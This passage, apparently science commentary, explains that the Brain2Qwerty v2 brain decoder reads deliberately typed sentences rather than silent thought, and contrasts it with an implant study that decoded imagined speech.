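Brain2Qwerty v2 decodes a sentence that someone is deliberately typing, though Road to VR's headline mentions telepathy. It learned from people who cooperated for ten hours each. Yang and colleagues treat spoken, inner and heard language as separate problems because each involves different brain activity, so success with typed sentences isn't evidence that a system can decode silent thought.

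If a volunteer thought of a sentence without moving their hands, the encoder would have no finger movements to decode, and any fluent sentence Qwen3 produced would be made up.

Implants have gone further in this direction. BIT decoded sentences that its two participants only imagined saying, though they imagined them deliberately.
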